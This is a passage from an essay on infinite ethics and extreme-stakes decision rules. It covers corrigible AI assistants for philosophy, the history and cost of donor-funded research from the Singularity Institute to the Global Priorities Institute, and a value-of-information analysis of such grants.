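The usual ways of adjusting a model's behaviour helped only a little. Huang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0 and compared 112 patterns of response, four for each model, before and after telling the models to imagine being human. The instruction moved 23 patterns closer to human behaviour and left 73 unchanged. They also compared three models with versions given further training in following instructions. The trained versions bid lower in 25 of 48 comparisons, but 30 of 42 patterns of response stayed the same.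 Training can therefore make answers look more cautious without giving a model a consistent attitude to risk.

The prizes were in dollars, so the experiment doesn't test whether any model has unbounded utility. No comparable experiment appears to have been published on Pascal's mugging, in which a model would have to respond to someone's threat or promise instead of stated odds. Such an experiment would be a more useful test for a system that reads messages from strangers.

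### Leaving the question until later

Thornley, a co-author of the Forethought report on risk-averse AIs, considered working on questions like those on Dai's list but chose other AI safety research. Thornley agrees that they are important but thinks they are extremely hard to answer. A serious attempt at just one would mean studying at least ten papers and probably writing something as long as a book, and the researcher would probably still not be confident of the answer. Even a confident researcher would struggle to persuade anyone else. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics, and few philosophers accepted his conclusions.

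Thornley instead proposes building corrigible assistants that have no philosophical views of their own to act on, and using them to study the questions later. Such an assistant could set out every position on a problem, the main objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this, and they make mistakes that later philosophers have to find.

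Dai replies that the map could grow exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it people need to solve a given problem. Philosophers who have read the same arguments already reach opposite conclusions. The assistants would need good judgment about which arguments to pursue, and people might have to make urgent decisions before they could read what the assistants had written. Many people would be tempted to let the AIs decide. Dai therefore sees the difficulty of philosophy as a reason to pause AI development. Thornley would agree if solving these problems first seemed likely to improve the future greatly, but is more optimistic about waiting to solve them.

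Soares and Fallenstein had given another reason for caution about delegating, which is that people need to understand a task well enough to ask for the right thing. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but it would be much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" without that theory. In infinite ethics, people could ask an AI to prove that a set of principles is consistent and check the proof, but they have no similar way to check whether it is right to accept fanaticism.

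Thornley has also found language models "surprisingly bad" at formal philosophy, including inventing proofs, following arguments and finding counterexamples, even though they are good at mathematics. This may be because developers can train models on mathematics by checking answers automatically, which is hard to do in philosophy, or because the training text contains a lot of bad philosophical reasoning. Models are improving quickly, so this may change. But if they become excellent at proofs before they become good at judging premises, they will help most with proofs, the part of infinite ethics where human researchers have already made the most progress.

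Other dangers may also deserve attention first. In November 2025 Dai published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list of neglected problems that includes the possibility of influencing universes far larger than our own. A commenter proposed ranking such problems by how plausibly each could cause a catastrophe even if AI were corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. The commenter thought the most esoteric problems could wait, by that standard, until an aligned AI existed. They also suggested that the longer a problem goes without anyone describing a clear path to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one.

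One way early choices could last is through the first AIs' influence on later ones. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if an AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself, its effects on the world depend on how well the original version reasons about those changes. If people asked an obedient AI to plan the settlement of space and, without much thought, told it to discount the future by 1 per cent a year, it would have little reason to design successors that care more about the distant future. If those successors later advised people on ethics, they might also present the arguments in a way that favoured the original choice.

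This is a good reason not to build a cap, a discount rate or a threshold for small probabilities permanently into an AI. But designers can work out later which of these, if any, is correct, as long as people can still change the AI's rule and the AI refers extreme cases to them before acting.

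## The case for funding the research, and what donors have paid for

Even if AI designers can wait for answers, donors might want to fund the research now, because they also have to decide which causes do the most good. Around 2009, Brian Tomasik, an American writer on reducing suffering who then used the name Alan Dawrst, made this case to other utilitarians.

### The donor's argument

Tomasik argued that a discovery can easily change which acts do the most good. A few years earlier, he had realised that animals can feel pain. If some other kind of being also turned out to suffer, and vastly outnumbered all the creatures we now think can feel, the best action might be whatever helped those beings most. Tomasik thought that answering open questions of method, such as how to evaluate our impact in an infinite universe, could also change which acts are best. Money spent on research might therefore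 do more good than the same money spent on direct aid, even if the research improved our understanding only slightly.

He also argued from scale. There is some chance that humans will go on to affect far more sentient beings than will ever live on Earth. Even if that chance is small, the expected value of preparing for it seemed enormous to him.

This reasoning led him to the Singularity Institute, although he doubted that AI would ever improve itself explosively and thought the probability might be very low. He compared preparing for it to wearing a seat belt on a short drive. He also thought several of the institute's subjects needed study whatever happened with AI, including decision theory, anthropics (what we can infer from the fact that we exist as observers) and "infinitarian consequentialism" (how to judge acts by their results when the universe contains infinite value).

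Tomasik's main doubt was that better decision theory is no use to people who apply it to the wrong goals, and could make them more effective at causing harm. He cared more about animal suffering than most people do, and he feared that even a friendly AI might fill the universe with wild animals if its makers gave too little thought to the animals' suffering. Someone with his values might do better to spend the money persuading people to care about wild animals. In response to his own doubt, he said that several people at the institute leaned towards utilitarianism, and that donors could arrange for research on a question they chose.

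That answer applies better to research on a specific question about suffering than to infinite ethics. A method for comparing infinite worlds works with almost any view of what makes a world good. Ord's hyperreal totals, for example, could count acres of wilderness as easily as happy lives. Whether a better method does any good therefore depends on who uses it.

### The 2010 Research Challenge

In late 2009 the Singularity Institute let donors choose which research proposal to support. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* explains that five sponsors had put up $100,000 to match every donation made by 28 February 2010, so the campaign could raise $200,000. Once a proposal was fully funded, the institute publicly committed to carrying it out. Some projects would go ahead even without full funding, but many would not.

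Tomasik advertised the scheme in *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), where he pointed out that anyone giving at least $1,000 could propose a new topic to Anna Salamon of the institute. He also reproduced the budget for a paper on anthropics:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Conference fees, air travel and motel | $1,400 |
| 1.9 researcher-months at $2,400 a month | $4,560 |
| Total | $5,960 |

The institute normally allowed 1.25 months for a conference paper, but it allowed 50% more time for this one because the author would have to bring together many topics.

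The monthly rate was very low. Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered fellows room, board and airfare if they needed it, but no other stipend. Supporters comparing charities put the cost of a two-year postdoc at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at $200,000, or about $8,300 a month. If the Singularity Institute's estimate had been typical, $200,000 would have paid for about 33 papers.

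One of the institute's researchers later said that donors had specifically funded only two papers. Most donors had no interest in choosing a project, and their money mainly went into general funds. The researcher also admitted that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to find skilled people who could make progress on the papers. Its plans for reporting back to donors had largely failed.

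Versions of many of the papers eventually appeared. One on the coherence of human goals appeared at a conference in 2010. Another, on containing a superintelligence, was accepted by a conference that was then cancelled. An outside author never delivered a paper on philanthropy and AI risk, and the person who took it over had not finished it when the researcher wrote. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, the institute's 2011 appeal, reports seven research papers published since the start of 2010, including some unrelated to the earlier challenge.

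The researcher did not mention infinite ethics, so the episode is little evidence of demand for that topic. But it does show how donors' attempts to buy theory by the paper can go wrong. The price list implied that the institute could get more of researchers' time whenever money came in, but the institute was short of people who could do the work.

By December 2009, Tomasik was paying for a series of papers at the institute on a question closely related to what AI would mean for the suffering of wild animals. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, credits him with $26,010 in total. It is unclear how much of that, if any, went to work on infinity.

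At least one person at the institute had worked on the problem. Notes from February 2011 published by Open Philanthropy (2011), a large American grantmaker, list Peter de Blanc as a research fellow. He had by then written both of his papers on infinite expected utilities and was trying to get a paper or two into a conference. Donors to the general budget may therefore have supported more of this research than donors who tried to fund it specifically.

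### Where later money went

Tomasik went on to co-found the Center on Long-Term Risk. The center gave infinity in ethics a priority of 6 out of 10 in a list of research questions that it now labels outdated. Some of the questions come directly from Tomasik's interest in whether people might one day create new universes in a laboratory. One is how much it matters if we avoid creating more universes when infinitely many already exist.

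Another question is how to compare infinities of different sizes. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, and for every infinite set there is a larger one. If a larger infinity of value always took priority over a smaller one, an agent would have to pursue the largest it could find. But there is no largest infinity, so the agent would have nothing to aim for.

Much more money, about $17.6 million in six awards, went to the Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy (2018) recommended a first grant of $3.1 million over five years. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) records another $3.3 million, to hire more research fellows in philosophy and economics. Good Ventures lists $3.3 million more in 2021, and Open Philanthropy lists $2.3 million in 2022. In 2023 the institute received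 $2.5 million in February (Good Ventures, *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)*, 2023) and $3.1 million in October (Good Ventures, *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)*, 2023).

Infinite ethics was never the main subject of the Global Priorities Institute, whose main programme was longtermism. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) includes infinite ethics in an appendix of existing academic work that served as useful background.

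Four years later, the topic was more prominent in the Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024). The agenda's opening part asks what to make of an infinite universe, and whether our main priority should then be to seek infinite payoffs. A later part on AI warns that giving a powerful AI "the wrong theory of infinite ethics" could make the future significantly worse, as could mistakes about welfare, population ethics and decision theory. The final part, on general issues, has the fullest list of questions about infinity, but the institute did not count most of these general issues as specific research priorities.

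The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its *History of GPI* lists about 160 papers by staff, affiliates and outside contributors. More than a dozen deal with infinite worlds, undefined expectations or tiny probabilities, including influential papers by Wilkinson, Tarsney, Russell, and Beckstead and Thomas.

Dividing $17.6 million by 160 gives $110,000 a paper, about 18 times the price of the anthropics paper in 2010. The figure is crude because the money also paid for workshops, fellowships and a training programme, and because authors based elsewhere wrote some of the papers. At that rate, a dozen papers on these problems would have cost about $1.3 million.

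Other donors have funded related theory. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) reports a grant of $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of advanced AI and how to align it. The fund manager, Oliver Habryka, did not fully understand the research agenda and relied mainly on references from other researchers. This difficulty is common in funding abstract work, and it favours researchers whom existing experts already know. The fund is now closing, as *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains, and a new fund for early-stage projects on AI risk supports much of the same work.

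On Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, Chi Nguyen, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld asked for money to study how AI systems reason about decision theory. They argue that the work is urgent because an AI that favours causal decision theory will want its successors to favour it too. Early AI systems could also influence people's views on the subject, since most people know little about it and can ask a chatbot more easily than an expert.

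Thomas Larsen, one of the donors, thought the work very promising but worried that it might well make no progress, and that any progress might be harmful. Larsen also noted that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, does not fund this type of work, which leaves far fewer possible donors.

In 2025, a former MIRI researcher received about $100,000 from one private donor through Manifund. The money supports work on when a self-modifying AI will keep its safety properties. The proposal budgets $144,000 a year, including health insurance. MIRI has disbanded the programme that did this research, and the applicant knew of nobody else continuing it apart from a few students. These grants are for decision theory and the foundations of AI rather than infinite ethics, but they show how few people and donors keep such fields going.

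### What an answer would be worth

The value of research depends on how likely it is to change what somebody does, and on how much better the new choice would be. Suppose a foundation will spend $100 million on either project A or project B. One will save 20,000 lives and the other none, but which one depends on an unsettled question in ethics. The foundation is 60 per cent confident that project A is the one that will save lives.

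If it chooses now, it picks A and expects to save 0.6 × 20,000 = 12,000 lives. If it knew the answer, it would save 20,000, so the answer would save 8,000 more lives. A donor with another $100,000 could pay for research with a 1 per cent chance of finding the answer, which would save 80 lives on average. At $5,000 a life, the same money would save 20 lives directly. The research is the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.25 per cent.

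The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If the foundation is already 90 per cent confident in A, the answer is worth only 2,000 lives, and the research does no better than direct aid. The research also only matches direct aid if the foundation is 60 per cent confident but there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the research produces a persuasive wrong answer. Acting on that answer, the foundation would save nobody instead of an expected 12,000, so the risk cuts the average gain from 80 lives to 20. If the foundation would choose A whatever the philosophers found, the research is worth nothing to it.

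Nobody knows whether $100,000 spent on infinite ethics has a 1 per cent chance of settling a question that matters. If each $100,000 did, the $1.3 million spent so far would have had only about a 12 per cent chance, so the lack of a settled answer is weak evidence against the estimate. But the lack of an answer fits a 0.1 per cent chance even better, and at 0.1 per cent direct aid would be the better choice.

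### The circularity

Tomasik's argument does not depend on the chance of success being close to 1 per cent. He accepted that explosive AI progress might be highly improbable, that the institute's influence might be minuscule and that efforts to build friendly AI would almost certainly fail. He still favoured the donation because he thought the consequences of success would be vast enough to outweigh the low odds.

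Suppose that choosing the right theory would save 10⁴⁰ future lives, and that a donation to the research has one chance in 10³⁰ of making the difference. The donation would save 10 billion lives in expectation, compared with 20 from direct aid. It would remain the better choice at any probability above 2 in 10³⁹, and no evidence could show that the true probability is lower than that.

This calculation relies on adding up value without limit and multiplying it by however small a probability. Whether to do that is one of the main questions the research is supposed to answer. Other rules from the debate give different verdicts on the same donation:

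| Rule | Research | Direct aid | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives, with no cap | 10 billion | 20 | Research |
| Utility 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*), with *k* at 10 billion lives | 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Direct aid |
| Ignore probabilities below one in 10,000 | 0 | 20 | Direct aid |
| Ordinary infinity, if either option might lead to infinite good | ∞ | ∞ | Tie |

The argument works only if the donor accepts something like the first rule. But a donor who is sure of that rule has already settled one of the questions they would be paying researchers to investigate.

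A donor who is unsure which rule is right might give each rule a probability and average the results, but the result then depends on the scale. If the donor measures everything in lives, the first rule contributes billions and determines the result even if the donor thinks it very unlikely to be correct. If the donor puts every rule on a scale from 0 to 1, the first rule loses that advantage. Choosing a scale therefore raises the same question about capping value.

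*Creating Infinite Suffering*, Tomasik's essay on laboratory universes, drew a similar response. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* uses it as a case study in arguments from small probabilities and enormous stakes. The post's author lists several possible reasons for resisting such arguments, but cannot tell which is right. People model remote possibilities poorly, so perhaps they should assign them much lower probabilities. Social pressure may make strange arguments hard to accept. The author may also simply prefer certainty to maximising utility in extreme cases. Lowering the probabilities wouldn't help much by itself here, because they would have to fall so far.

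The foundation example avoids this circularity. It involves 20,000 lives and a 0.4 per cent chance that the research changes the decision, so the first three rules in the table all favour the research. However large the stakes, a donor who wants a reason to fund infinite ethics that doesn't assume the answer therefore needs evidence that a grant has an ordinary chance of changing a decision somebody will make.

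### Importance, progress and neglect

The most important decision that infinite ethics might change is what to do about the long-term future. If the correct theory ranked infinite payoffs above everything else, it would overturn almost every existing priority. But infinite ethics could also support familiar advice in several ways. Tarsney and Wilkinson found that the finite argument for longtermism can still hold in some infinite universes. Many longtermists also have other reasons to favour Carlsmith's advice to help civilisation mature. If that advice is right, the theory has little effect on today's grants. Carlsmith's suggestion also competes with the research for funding, because a donor could instead pay for work to prevent disasters that would stop civilisation from maturing.

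Designers of AI systems might use the research sooner if they had to choose a permanent rule for extreme stakes. That possibility gives the work some practical importance even if it never changes a donor's priorities.

Researchers have made progress since Tomasik wrote. The proofs by Christiano, Goodsell and Russell show what someone must give up to hold each position. But they haven't led to agreement on what to give up, and Tomasik's argument depends on near-agreement, because a theory can't redirect much money while most donors and experts reject it.

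The field also has fewer sources of money than it had a few years ago. The Global Priorities Institute has closed, and the Long-Term Future Fund is closing. The work will not stop, because universities still employ philosophers and economists who study infinite value. The institute also expected other researchers to continue many of its lines of research.

A grant might achieve more now than in 2010, when the Singularity Institute had money on offer but couldn't find enough people to write the papers. More than a dozen people have now published serious work on these problems, and some have lost an institution that supported their work. A donor could pay for a year of a proven researcher's time instead of hoping that a visiting fellow would finish a paper in two months.

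### What money buys when AI can prove theorems

AI systems now prove hard theorems, which should make part of this research much cheaper. Many of its open problems are precise enough for an AI to attempt. One is whether de Blanc's second theorem extends to agents that care about the world beyond their percepts. Another is whether any hyperreal method can value gambles in proportion to both their prizes and their probabilities, as Ord hopes. A computer can check whether the resulting proofs are correct, so donors would not have to rely on references for that.

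The saving on a whole paper would be smaller. At the former MIRI researcher's budget of $12,000 a month, the 1.9 months once planned for the anthropics paper would cost $22,800. If half of that time went into proofs and an AI could do them for almost nothing, the cost would fall to about $11,400. Even a perfect theorem prover couldn't reduce it further, because the other half of the time would go into finding a good question, choosing the assumptions and explaining why anyone should accept them.

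Choosing the assumptions is the hard part of infinite ethics. An AI can prove that completeness, unbounded utility and weak dominance conflict, but the proof does not determine which of them to give up. A theorem also cannot settle whether Pareto should apply to people or to places.

Proofs that are easy to produce would still help with that choice indirectly, because people often give up a principle when they learn what it implies. Russell's proof that the premises of the Indus Valley argument contradict each other removed one reason for accepting fanaticism. An AI that could search for hundreds of such consequences might change more minds than a few philosophers working by hand. But knowing a principle's consequences doesn't always settle whether to accept it. Russell and Isaacs worked out the consequences of the countable sure-thing principle in detail and still were not sure that it is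 right.

Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld have turned to this harder part. In an update on Manifund, Nguyen describes a dataset the team built to measure "conceptual reasoning", meaning reasoning about questions where nobody has access to the true answer, as in much of philosophy. They are using it to develop an AI critic that can write good objections to an argument. They think they are close to one that writes high-quality LessWrong comments, and Anthropic has shown interest in the dataset.

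Such a critic could be very useful for catching bad arguments, such as the failed counterexample to de Blanc's theorem. Training a critic to judge whether fanaticism is true would be much harder. Experts who have read the same proofs disagree, so the trainers would have to decide whose judgement counts as correct. A donor who funds the critic would then also be funding somebody's answer to the question, perhaps without noticing.
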